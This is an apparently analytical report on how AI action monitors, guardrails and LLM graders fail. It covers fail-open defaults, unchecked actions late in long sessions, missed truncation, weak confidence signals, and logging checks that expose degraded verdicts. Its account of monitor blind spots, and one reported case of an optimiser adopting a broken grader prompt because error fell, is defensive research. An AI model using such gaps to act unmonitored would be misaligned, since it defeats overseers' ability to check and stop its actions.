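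When a monitor falls back on asking the user, safety depends on the user's attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is discouraging for a fallback that asks people about actions in long conversations. But auto mode's users will have seen far fewer prompts by that point, so they may be more alert than the testers, who also weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default.

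### Guardrails that fail open and records that stay empty

Algolia's guardrails, as documented in July 2026, check messages to and from an agent for content such as competitor names, off-topic questions or confidential information. If the call to the filtering model times out, hits a rate limit or returns an error, the message goes through. Developers see the error in the test environment, but in production the guardrails "fail open silently", according to Algolia. Algolia lists an expired key for the model provider as one cause of these failures. An expired key keeps failing until someone replaces it, so the guardrail could be off for weeks while the agent appears to work normally. This matters much more for a guardrail that protects confidential information than for one that blocks competitor names.

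A safety monitor that fails open can still report that its check did not finish. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* (April 2026 version) explains that requests to Azure OpenAI still complete if the content filter is down or too slow, but the response then includes an error entry with the message "The contents are not filtered". An application can check for this entry and withhold the text. The response still has a success status code, so an application that checks only the code will miss the warning.

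Acteon lets the operator choose whether to block or allow an action when the evaluator fails. By default it blocks the action, though versions up to 0.1.x let it through. It keeps separate counters for allowed actions, denied actions and evaluator errors. The error counter rises under either setting, so operators can see how often the check fails. If errors counted as denials, operators could mistake an outage for an increase in bad requests.

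API7's AISIX, a gateway for traffic between applications and AI models, changed its default in the same way in version 0.11.0. When a guardrail fails open, AISIX records a reason, such as a timeout. When it fails closed, the main label reads "blocked", as it does for a real violation, and a second label gives the type of error. *Guardrail Behavior*, part of the AISIX documentation, also warns against inferring too much from missing entries. The gateway runs no guardrails on its routes for stored files, so the guardrail fields in those records stay empty. On some other routes, it checks text it could only partly decode and doesn't record a bypass. An empty field can therefore mean that a check found nothing, that it covered only part of the content, or that no check ran.

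| System | Default when the check fails | What shows the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | blocks, or asks the user if the conversation is too long | a message in the session |
| Azure OpenAI's content filter | allows | an error entry in the response |
| Algolia's guardrails | allows | no error in production |
| Acteon | blocks | a separate error counter |
| AISIX | blocks | a label with the type of error |

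### One million actions with 0.5% unchecked

If agents send one million actions to a monitor in a day and 0.5% of the checks return no verdict, 5,000 actions go unchecked. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex at OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions went to the reviewer, which denied 7, or about 1% of those it saw. At that rate, the monitor would have denied about 49 of the 5,000 unchecked actions. A fail-open system would run those 49, and a fail-closed system would block about 4,950 that the monitor would have approved.

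How much this matters depends on which checks fail. In a hypothetical deployment, a monitor is meant to check every action in 9,000 short sessions of 100 actions each and 100 long sessions of 1,000 actions each. In the first scenario, every check has a 0.5% chance of failing. In the second, long transcripts overflow the monitor's context window, so the last 50 actions of every long session go unchecked.

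| | Failures spread evenly | Failures at the end of long sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked actions | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Sessions with at least one | about 3,650 | 100 |
| Unchecked share in long sessions | 0.5% | 5% |
| Typical run of unchecked actions | 1 | 50 |
| Still unchecked after one retry | about 25 | 5,000 |

Evenly spread failures are a small problem under either policy. With a fail-closed system, one retry settles all but about 25 of them. With a fail-open system, they add little to the monitor's own mistakes. Anthropic's two-stage classifier missed 17% of the overeager actions, and letting 0.5% of actions through unchecked would raise that to

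0.995 × 17% + 0.5% = 17.4%

The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in the 17% figure. That test had only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In the long sessions, a fail-open system misses every harmful action among the last 50, however good the monitor is. If a harmful plan needs three actions, the chance that all three go unchecked is about one in eight million when failures are independent, but it is certain if all three are among those last 50. The monitor may already miss more harmful actions late in long sessions, because monitors do worse on very long transcripts. The estimate of 49 may also be too low, since it assumes late actions in long sessions are no riskier than others.

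A fail-closed system avoids this harm, but it blocks the last 50 checked actions in each of the 100 long tasks. If the system asks a person instead, each of those tasks produces 50 prompts in a row. Developers may then be tempted to make the system fail open on long tasks, where doing so is most dangerous. Shortening the transcript or using a monitor with a larger context window addresses the cause.

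The overall failure rate is 0.5% in both scenarios, and a simple alarm may miss failures that are spread over the day. Penserai suggests an alert when evaluator errors average more than 0.1 a second over five minutes. One million checks a day is about 11.6 a second, so a 0.5% failure rate spread evenly produces only about 0.06 errors a second, which is below the threshold. If the same 5,000 failures came from a single outage of about seven minutes, the average would pass the threshold within seconds. Counting failures by session length would reveal the long-session problem.

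### Public evidence on failure rates

The 0.5% is hypothetical because the companies behind these systems publish little about how often checks fail to finish. Microsoft, Algolia, Penserai and API7 document what happens after a failure but not how often failures occur. Anthropic and OpenAI publish more about their monitors, but their figures measure the quality of verdicts. Anthropic reports that the two-stage classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests and denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager ones. They say OpenAI monitors added latency in production, but they do not report what share of reviews timed out.

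These figures might include failed checks. If a test counts every blocked action as a success, it includes dangerous commands that a fail-closed system blocked without its monitor ever assessing them. Neither company explains how its tests treated missing verdicts. If Anthropic's test counted them as blocks, at most 0.4% of the checks on ordinary actions failed. If the test excluded those cases or reran the checks, the figure puts no upper limit on the failure rate.

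Release notes are the best public evidence that such failures occur in practice. Before version 2.1.216 of Claude Code, an expired login token made every classifier request fail, and auto mode denied every checked action until something refreshed the token. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions this affected. The dental study measured missing scores, up to 1.6% for one local grader, but that grader scored finished answers offline, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a monitor that has to answer within seconds would fail.

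## Whether confidence and abstention warn of a degraded verdict

The harness receives an error when a monitor's check times out. But when a grader finishes its check on half a log, or after too little reasoning, the only possible warning is in its reply, as an abstention or a low-confidence verdict.

### Abstention when the evidence is withheld

The most direct test of abstention comes from fact-checking, where a grader compares a claim with a packet of passages. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims investigated by professional fact-checkers. The graders could answer "supported", "refuted" or "conflicting evidence", or abstain by answering "not enough information". Each claim had two packets of the same size. One mixed the fact-checkers' evidence with passages about other claims,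 and the other had only passages about other claims, picked for their similar wording.

| | Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Definite verdicts with the evidence | 203 of 300 | 146 of 300 |
| Share of these that were right | 75% | 81% |
| Definite verdicts without the evidence | 43 of 300 | 21 of 300 |
| Of these, matching the fact-checkers' label | 27 | 17 |

Both graders abstained on most claims when the evidence was missing. Most of the remaining 43 and 21 verdicts matched the correct label, so those counts can't be read as error rates. The graders may have relied on their training data or on passages about other claims. Either way, the recorded verdict does not show that the evidence was missing.

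Abstentions are also a poor warning because graders often abstain when no evidence has been lost. With the evidence in the packet, the larger grader abstained on 151 claims and recognised only 44 of the 105 supported ones, while the smaller grader recognised 72. In one case, the larger grader abstained because a passage about two men imprisoned for throwing bacon at a mosque didn't repeat the names in the claim. If a harness lost the evidence for one in ten claims that have a definite answer, then at the rates in this study, only about 29% of the smaller grader's abstentions and 19% of the larger one's would be due to the lost evidence.

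Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that their models differed mainly in how readily they decide rather than in how well they distinguish the two situations. The researchers tested every model with reasoning switched off, so graders that reason may do better.

A stricter procedure requires a quotation for every verdict. Two model calls propose findings with quotations, a program checks that each quotation exists, and another call judges what the quotation shows without knowing which side proposed it. Without the evidence, this procedure still gave definite verdicts on 38 claims with the 9B model in every role, and on 25 with the 27B model as auditor. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. To refute it, the 9B version cited a passage in the packet about an unrelated news story from a prank website called React 365, and the program accepted the quotation because it was genuine.

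### Abstentions that the grader did not make

A companion study, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), shows that a recorded abstention may come from validation rules rather than from the grader. In this system, a program checks each reply against the rules and replaces a verdict that fails them with "not enough information". Of 293 claims, 34 had a definite answer but ended with that label. For 33 of these, the complete evidence was in the prompt. Of those 33, the grader had abstained on 15, and the rules had overridden a definite verdict on the other 18.

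In one of the 18, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. In its reasoning, the grader correctly concluded that the evidence refuted the claim, but its verdict field read "supported". The program found no supporting passage, so it recorded an abstention. Another rule requires a second check when a claim reports what someone said. The word "declared" in a claim about the first coronavirus case in a county triggered this rule, as did "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states". On the 100 AVeriTeC claims, the rules lowered the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65.

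When ten graders from eight model families read identical packets, each abstained on between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims with definite answers. Of these abstentions, 391 came from the graders themselves and 85 from the rules. A developer who sees only the final label can't tell which kind it is, and so doesn't know whether to look for missing evidence, a cautious grader or a faulty rule. Pavlíček and colleagues did, however, keep malformed replies and timeouts separate from abstentions.

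### Related text that does not settle the question

Truncation rarely removes everything relevant, and the companion study suggests that abstention works much less well when some related text remains. The study includes 65 claims about Wikipedia topics for which "not enough information" is the right answer. In the first set-up, the grader's small collection of passages contained nothing on the subject of 39 of these claims, and the grader got only one wrong. For the other 26, the collection contained sentences about a closely related claim, and the grader got 15 wrong.

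In the second set-up, the system searched all of Wikipedia, which has pages on all of these subjects. The number of correct abstentions fell from 49 to 14, and 48 of the 51 errors were definite verdicts. Some of these verdicts may be defensible, since the full Wikipedia may contain evidence that the annotators didn't find. But like truncated prompts, the prompts contained text on the right subject without the part that would decide the verdict.

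AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues subtitled "Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions", had already reported that models answer when they should abstain. The newer work shows more precisely which kinds of incomplete text cause the problem.

In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) studied abstention in question answering, not grading. They asked models multiple-choice questions, such as which disease the drug lovastatin treats, with "not enough information to tell" among the options. The accompanying page named the exact disease (familial hyperlipidemia), only its broader family (hyperlipidemia), or neither. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.8% of questions when the page named neither and on 55.3% when it named only the family.

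That comparison is weaker than it looks because the two groups contain different questions, and Qwen2.5-7B abstained less on the second group even when it had no page. Correcting for this shrinks its gap to 1.1 points, which could easily be chance. The average gap for three models of similar size is still 13.8 points.

The better evidence comes from asking the same question with two edited versions of one page. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 70.0% of questions when Rayeed and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease, and on 43.8% when they instead replaced the disease's name with that of its disease family. Averaged over the three models, using the family name rather than deleting the sentences lowered abstention by 17.4 percentage points and raised wrong answers by 5.1. The remaining 12.3 points must be additional right answers. The page with the family name is therefore worse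 only if a wrong answer does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is plausible for a grader whose abstentions go to a person for review, because nobody reviews a confident wrong verdict.

Telling the models to abstain when a page named only a broad category raised abstention by 15.2 points on those pages, by 14.0 points on pages that named neither the category nor the exact disease, and by 9.1 points on pages that named the exact disease. Like the larger fact-checking grader, the models became more cautious overall without getting much better at recognising the incomplete pages. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, so frontier models may behave differently.

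### When finding nothing supports a verdict

Some verdicts depend on something being absent. For example, a monitor may have to confirm that an agent never sent customer data outside the company. If the log shows no such transfer, the monitor can conclude that none happened only if the log would have shown one.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, turn this into an exact rule. Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope of the evidence. If the evidence doesn't mention the thing in question, the right answer is

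"no" if the evidence is complete for S(E) and S(q) ⊆ S(E), and UNKNOWN otherwise

Suppose the question is whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and the phrase doesn't appear in the evidence. If the evidence is a complete index of all titles, the answer is "no". If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is UNKNOWN because the list is partial. If it is a complete index of the main track only, the answer is also UNKNOWN because such a paper may have been in another track. Likewise, a monitor with half a log has partial evidence, and one with a complete record of shell commands can't rule out a transfer through the browser.

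Min and colleagues built 2,500 pairs of test cases in which the question and the listed facts are the same and only the completeness or scope of the evidence differs. This is question answering too, but the task is close to what a grader does when it checks for violations. One of the prompts asks for a structured certificate with three fields:

1. the scope of the question
2. the scope of the evidence and whether it is complete
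3. yes or no, depending on whether the evidence fully covers the question

A fixed rule then turns "yes" into a negative answer and "no" into UNKNOWN. Only the third field counts, and the model fills it in itself, so it can contradict the first two. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of UNKNOWN cases that the model wrongly answered "no", and the second is the share of justified "no" cases that it wrongly answered UNKNOWN.

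| Model | Rule stated in the prompt | Rule plus step-by-step reasoning | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.9% / 13.2% | 27.9% / 4.4% | 20.4% / 14.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.3% / 19.6% | 12.4% / 7.8% | 13.3% / 11.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 44.6% / 5.4% | 24.8% / 4.9% | 55.6% / 1.9% |

The certificate helped Qwen and Haiku but hurt Gemma, compared with stating the rule alone. Asking for step-by-step reasoning beat the certificate with all three models if both kinds of error count equally. When a certificate led to a wrong answer, the description of the evidence was the first field to go wrong in 45% to 72% of cases, depending on the model.

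The models did worst when only the type of source, such as a list of search results, indicated that the evidence was partial. With the four main prompts, they recognised this evidence as incomplete in 0% to 27.9% of cases. Silent truncation should be at least as hard to recognise, because the prompt may still describe a truncated log as the agent's log. But when the text stated whether it was complete, and the prompt combined the rule with step-by-step reasoning, the models answered both cases of a pair correctly at least 94.9% of the time.

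Results on real documents varied more. In one test, Min and colleagues removed some titles from the indexes of two conference proceedings, much as truncation would. With the certificate, Qwen correctly answered UNKNOWN in 91.7% of cases, Haiku in 12.0% and Gemma in 1.9%.

These results are further reason to mark each cut with a placeholder. The harness could also fill in the certificate's completeness field itself, because it can record whether it shortened the log.

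### Stated confidence, agreement and internal activations

If a grader doesn't abstain, its confidence might still show that something is wrong. A confidence figure usually comes from token probabilities, the grader's own stated confidence or the agreement between repeated replies. According to *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026), these methods often suffer from bias, instability, overconfidence or high cost.

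Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, compared two of them with a newer method, the linear probe, on graders that pick the better of two answers. For stated confidence, the prompt asks the grader to give a confidence score with its verdict. For agreement, the harness sends the same prompt ten times and uses the share of replies that give the most common verdict. A linear probe is a simple formula that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and returns the probability that the verdict is right. Training sets the formula's weights on thousands of verdicts with known labels, by minimising

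average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the average calibration error of six graders with 8 to 70 billion parameters, calculated from the published values. The probes' training data came from the same collection as the first two test sets.

| Test set | Stated confidence | Agreement of ten replies | Linear probe |
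|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 13.4 points | 16.5 points | 4.2 points |
| PPE Preference | 16.4 points | 16.8 points | 6.6 points |
| JudgeBench | 16.2 points | 19.0 points | 8.5 points |
| RewardBench | 4.0 points | 8.2 points | 12.9 points |

Probes were clearly better than stated confidence on three of the four sets. The exception was RewardBench, which is easier. The graders were usually right there, so their high stated confidence happened to match their accuracy, while the probes were too cautious.

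Good calibration alone does not identify the wrong verdicts. If a grader is right 70% of the time, a probe that always returns 70% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. AUROC measures the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On JudgeBench, probes scored between 0.52 and 0.71 depending on the grader, and stated confidence scored between 0.47 and 0.69. Probes also need access to the model's activations, which customers of a hosted model such as Claude don't have.

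Radharapu and colleagues did not test truncated prompts, so how each signal would respond to them is partly guesswork. Stated confidence should fall only if the grader detects the missing text, which it seldom does. The closest measurement is in *CLADE*, which defines confidence as the probability the model assigns to its chosen option. Confidence was less informative when the text was incomplete. Its AUROC was 0.73 to 0.87 on pages that named the exact disease, but 0.59 to 0.72 on pages that named only the disease family. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had an average confidence of 0.77 to 0.99 in their wrong guesses. When a page stated only that the drug moxifloxacin treats pneumonia, all five models chose a specific bacterial pneumonia, some with a confidence of nearly 1.

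Agreement between repeated calls can't reveal text that was cut from the prompt, because every call receives the same cut prompt. If the harness has removed the loan answer's recommendation and the remaining calculations are sound, ten calls may well all return "correct". Agreement does show how much a grader's verdict varies by chance, which may reveal that the grader had too little compute for a hard item.

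In the fact-checking data, a grader often repeated its errors even with a complete prompt. Pavlíček and colleagues had the 9B grader read each packet five times with the passages in a different order, and all five readings agreed on 200 of the 300 claims. On the 94 claims that both a single reading and the majority of five got wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict 81 times. A second model isn't necessarily more independent. Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, from different companies, gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong. Many of these shared errors were probably needless abstentions, since both models abstained often.

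A probe could detect truncation that the grader doesn't mention, if the truncation leaves a trace in the grader's activations. But the probe can only use patterns that accompanied wrong verdicts in its training data, so developers would probably have to include truncated prompts in that data.

### Calibrated votes and prediction sets

Two further methods take the grader's votes or scores and use labelled examples to work out how far to trust them.

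Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, start from repeated votes for answer A, answer B or a tie. A majority vote treats a 7–5 split like a 12–0 split. Their method first calculates two numbers:

margin = ½ × ln((votes for A + 1) / (votes for B + 1))

tie signal = ln((tie votes + 1) / (all votes + 1))

The margin is 0.14 for a 7–5 split and 1.28 for 12–0. A three-parameter formula, fitted on a small labelled set, turns the two numbers into probabilities that A is better, B is better, or they are tied. The method then picks the verdict with the lowest expected error, where reversing a preference counts twice as much as confusing a preference with a tie.

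With 12 calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash, this approach was 5 to 14 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote on all eight tasks. In most cases, 60 to 80 labelled pairs gave nearly the full benefit. The main results measure the chosen verdicts, so they don't show how well calibrated the probabilities are. Dadkhahi and colleagues also note that graders almost always reported high confidence when asked, which is one reason to use vote counts instead.

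The formula is fitted to the grader's votes under particular conditions. Gemini judged between 12.4% and 37.6% of the same pairs to be ties, depending on which of three similar prompts it received. Parameters fitted on translation also worked poorly on most other tasks, and switching from complete to truncated prompts could make them work just as poorly. If 12 calls on a truncated prompt all favour A, the formula returns the same high probability as it would for 12 votes based on the whole text.

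Conformal prediction returns a set of plausible scores instead of a single one. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, applied it to four older graders that scored summaries from 1 to 5. They compared the graders' scores with human scores on a calibration set, sorted the gaps by size and took a high-ranking gap as the threshold. With 99 calibration items and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest gap. For a new summary,

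prediction set = all scores from 1 to 5 within the threshold of the grader's score

With a threshold of 1, a grader's score of 3 gives the set 2, 3 and 4. The sets met the 90% target for every combination of grader and quality, with actual rates from 92.8% to 100%. But many were too wide to be useful. The average set contained 3.0 of the five possible scores for relevance and 4.9 for fluency.

Gupta and Kumar recommend trusting narrow sets and considering human review for the widest ones. Across all graders and qualities, wider sets went with larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.58, but within a single quality the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.34. This is unsurprising because each combination of grader and quality has one threshold, so the width varies only when a set is cut off by the end of the scale. With a threshold of 1, a score of 5 gives the set 4 and 5, the narrowest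 possible. A grader that overrates a truncated answer and gives it a 5 would therefore look especially reliable.

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) bases its intervals on the numerical scores that the model assigns to possible next tokens, so two answers with the same grade can get intervals of different widths. An interval might widen for a truncated answer, but only if the missing text makes the model less certain.

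Any conformal guarantee also requires new items to resemble the calibration items. Gupta and Kumar met this condition by splitting one data set at random. Suppose a developer calibrates on whole answers, and the sets contain the human score 90% of the time. Later the harness starts to cut a fifth of the answers, and for those the sets are right only half the time. The overall rate falls to

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

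The sets look the same as before, so the developer won't notice that the guarantee has been lost unless someone collects new human scores. Calibrating separately on truncated answers would restore the guarantee, probably with wider sets. But that requires a record of which answers were truncated, and a developer with that record doesn't need a confidence signal to find them.

### Calibration while the limits tighten

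None of these studies measured a grader's calibration while gradually reducing its text, tokens or time, and there seems to be no published test of this. Two studies of other tasks varied the reasoning budget, but neither is a good substitute.

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions with budgets of roughly 0, 128, 512 and 2,048 reasoning tokens. They argue that reasoning beyond a certain point makes a model overconfident. But their reported calibration error fell from 10.4 points at 128 tokens to 5.0 at 512 and 1.5 at 2,048, which would mean that a tighter budget makes calibration worse. They also report that confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every budget. These two results can't both be true of the same answers, because calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average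 accuracy. Only 574 of the study's 1,368 calls returned a valid response, so the study is weak evidence either way.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) varied the reasoning budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens. On one of its two data sets, accuracy fell from 66.9% without reasoning to 62.4% with it, and was 62.2% at the largest budget. But the model's task was to predict labels that experts had assigned, such as the confidence levels in climate reports, so these results don't show whether its confidence in its own verdicts is accurate.

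## Records and tests that expose degraded grading

Abstentions and stated confidence come from the grader, which usually has no information about what it is missing. The harness builds the prompt, makes the call and waits for the reply, so it can record truncation, a small compute budget or a timeout when it happens.

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, describes a case where such a record was missing. The study tested 12 models on questions about Indian financial regulation, with a small local model as the grader. The harness had been shortening long questions and answers before grading, which the study had not disclosed. After removing these cuts, Pall regraded the 449 answers whose text or reference answer had been affected, and 52 verdicts (12%) changed, 19 to correct and 33 to incorrect. The study did not rerun answers that had never been cut, so some of the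 changes could be ordinary variation between runs. Still, it is a rare example of the same items being graded with more and with less of their text cut. The net change of 14 verdicts is only 0.3% of the 4,128 graded answers, so the average score would not have revealed the problem.

Pall could not tell from the original data how many answers the tested models had left unfinished, because the harness had not stored finish reasons.

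### One record for each verdict

The table shows what a harness could store for three hypothetical grading calls with a limit of 32,000 prompt tokens and a 60-second timeout.

| Field | Normal call | Truncated call | Timed-out call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens intended | 12,400 | 38,200 | 21,500 |
| Prompt tokens sent | 12,400 | 32,000 | 21,500 |
| Input tokens reported by the API | 12,400 | 32,000 | none |
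| What the harness cut | nothing | 6,200 tokens from the end of the answer | nothing |
| Reasoning tokens used | 1,850 of 8,000 | 2,300 of 8,000 | unknown |
| Finish reason | completed | completed | none |
| Retries | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Elapsed time | 21 seconds | 34 seconds | 186 seconds |
| How the harness extracted the verdict | labelled final line | labelled final line | no verdict |
| Status | valid | input cut | timeout |
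| Score | correct | correct | empty |

The truncated call finished normally and returned a readable verdict, so only the token counts, the description of the cut and the status distinguish it from the normal call. Because the status has its own field, the developer can keep the score but exclude it from the results, or send the item to a grader with a larger context window.

The harness should count the tokens in the full prompt before anything shortens it. Comparing this count with the API's can reveal later cuts, such as those made by a local server, though small differences are normal if the harness only estimates token counts. Pall's corrected harness also sets the context window to fit the longest item plus a safety margin, and logs a check that each prompt fits.

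Grading records need a separate entry for each retry. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026), 11 of 6,204 grader replies were truncated or empty at first, and all 11 calls succeeded on retry. The harness never shortens the prompt for a retry, because a verdict based on less text would not be comparable with the others. However, a successful retry overwrites the failure, so the final record doesn't show which items were retried.

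Some evaluators also tell the grader when a response has been cut. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the harness removes the middle of any response longer than 60,000 characters and ends the prompt with a note about the cut.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for evaluation results, in which entries for single items can hold token usage, response time, stop reason and errors. These fields mainly describe the call to the tested model, so a grading call would need a second set of fields. Most published results also lack more basic information. About 99% of the evaluation runs in the project's database don't identify the platform that ran the model.

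### Categories that separate errors from wrong answers

A status field is useful only if its categories are distinct and the final score accounts for them. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) sorted 135,000 replies from three GPT models into six categories to see what changes when a company replaces one model with its successor. Programs scored the replies, but the same scheme could work for a model-based grader. The table shows the results for two successive models on IFBench, a test of following instructions.

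| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Treatment in the accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9,696 | 9,111 | success |
| Wrong | 4,528 | 4,534 | failure |
| Format failure | 771 | 1,352 | failure |
| Refusal | 5 | 3 | failure |
| Truncation | 0 | 0 | failure |
| API error | 0 | 0 | excluded, with the rate reported separately |

Accuracy fell by 3.9 percentage points with the newer model, but the number of wrong answers hardly changed. Nearly all of the drop came from format failures, and it shrank to 0.04 points when Xu and Wu used a scoring rule that ignores surface formatting. Counting all failures in one category would have made the newer model look worse at the task itself.

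The API error category is empty because the harness retried failed calls until they succeeded. The final counts therefore don't show how often calls failed, which is another reason to log retries.

Truncation has to be treated differently in grading calls. A truncated reply from the grader should be counted as a missing verdict, whose effect on the score has known bounds.

A separate label for failed items doesn't help if they still affect the score. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026), a study of question answering about company filings, labels failed grading calls and unreadable replies "Error". But its average includes these items, so the result depends on the score the software assigns them. *MLIRBench* (2026) replaces unreadable grader replies with a "conservative fallback record" and recomputes each total from its parts instead of using the grader's total. Recomputing the totals catches addition errors,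 but the fallback records can still shift the average.

### How each verdict was produced

Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, record the method behind every verdict. The benchmark tests what models know about English and Kiswahili for teaching children to read. For multiple-choice questions, a program looks for the chosen letter with six text patterns. If none matches, a language model reads the reply and tries to identify the letter. Three graders vote on short answers. Each row therefore has one of four labels:

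- "regex" if a text pattern found the letter
- "llm_judge" if the graders voted
- "llm_fallback" if a model recovered the letter
- "unscored" if no method produced a verdict

Unscored answers don't count as wrong. Lelièvre and colleagues leave them out of the accuracy figure and report their number beside it.

About nine in ten models never needed the fallback, but it made a large difference for some of the others. The table gives results for three models on the 137 English questions. The second and last columns are calculated from the published counts.

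| Model | Unread answers counted as wrong | Unread answers left out | Unread answers recovered | Recovered answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.3% | 92.2% | 94.2% | 34 of 34 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.0% | 53.6% | 48.9% | 15 of 40 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.3% | 27.3% | 27.0% | 1 of 5 |

Counting unread answers as wrong would have lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by about 25 points because of its formatting, while leaving them out would have inflated Qwen3-1.7B's score by almost five. No single rule suits both models, but the label lets anyone recompute the score under a different rule. It also identifies which verdicts depend on Claude Sonnet 5's reading of an answer. Since 34 of the recovered answers came from that model's predecessor, it would be worth having a person check some of them.

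### Verdict counts that can't be right

Developers can also look for faults in the verdicts as a whole. After the substring bug that turned every INCORRECT into CORRECT, Aamir and Bin Adil recommended checking for impossible values before trusting any label. Examples are a count of zero for an outcome that certainly occurs, or an accuracy far too high for a small model. If a share p of the answers is wrong and the grader recognises them, the chance of seeing no "incorrect" verdict among n independent items is

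(1 − p)ⁿ

Even if only 5% of the answers had been wrong, the chance of none in 200 would have been about 1 in 28,500.

A second warning sign is too little variation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model repeatedly rewrote a grader's prompt to bring its code-quality scores closer to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The grader then returned prose without any scores, and the harness silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for every quality being graded. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the system adopted the broken prompt.

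Suppose people give three programs scores of 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient grader gives them 4, 4 and 5. The lenient grader is off by an average of 1.33 points, but a failed grader that gives every program a 3 is off by only 0.67. The failed grader therefore looks better on average error, though checking the spread of its scores would reveal the failure.

Answer lengths can also suggest truncation, since uncut answers don't cluster at a logging limit. In Pall's data, 554 of the 4,128 stored answers were exactly as long as the harness's logging limit, which was 200, 300 or 500 characters depending on the script.

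Some faults appear only when the developer compares several fields. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, uses fixed rules to select suspicious positive scores, and a second model reviews the evidence for them. This audit found 143 unsupported scores, including some for runs that had timed out. It reviews only positive scores, so it can lower an agent's result but not raise it.

A reply can also pass a format check without containing a verdict. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found graders that returned valid but empty JSON. The harness should check that the required fields have usable values. If it stores the raw replies, it can run such checks later. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reparsed all 486,620 replies from its grader and found that fewer than 0.01% needed a more tolerant parser.

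Missing verdicts need a separate check because they may be concentrated in certain items. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), about 3.3% of grading calls still had no verdict after two retries. The study excluded these calls after finding that they were spread evenly across difficulty levels and task structures. That check is sensible, but missing verdicts could still be linked to the length of the material or to the correct verdict. Six graders judged the same records, so the other graders' verdicts on the missing items could show whether those items were less likely to pass.

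All these checks work best on large failures. If truncation changes some verdicts from correct to incorrect and about as many from incorrect to correct, as in Pall's regrading, the totals barely change.

### Questions that show whether the text arrived

A known-answer check asks the grader a question that it can answer only from a particular part of the prompt. For example, the harness might add a random four-digit code at the end of the material and require the grader to repeat it with the verdict. A grader that never received the code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. The harness has to insert the code before any step that might shorten the text, because a code added afterward could reach the grader even if the material before it had been cut.

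Checking only the end of an input won't reveal that the beginning was cut off. A demonstration in the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* prompts a small local model to summarise each of the six parts of Oscar Wilde's *The Ballad of Reading Gaol*, using context windows of three sizes. The poem has about 5,215 tokens. If the software keeps only the last 2,048, it drops the first three parts, or 61% of the poem, but the model still answers a question about the ending correctly. The model may also have seen the poem in training and could summarise a part it never received, so random codes are a better choice than famous texts.

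Codes at the start and end won't reveal a cut in the middle. A code every 1,000 tokens would reveal any continuous cut of at least that length, but a 32,000-token prompt would then contain about 32 codes, which might distract the grader. A developer could add these more frequent codes to a sample of items and use the API's token count for the rest.

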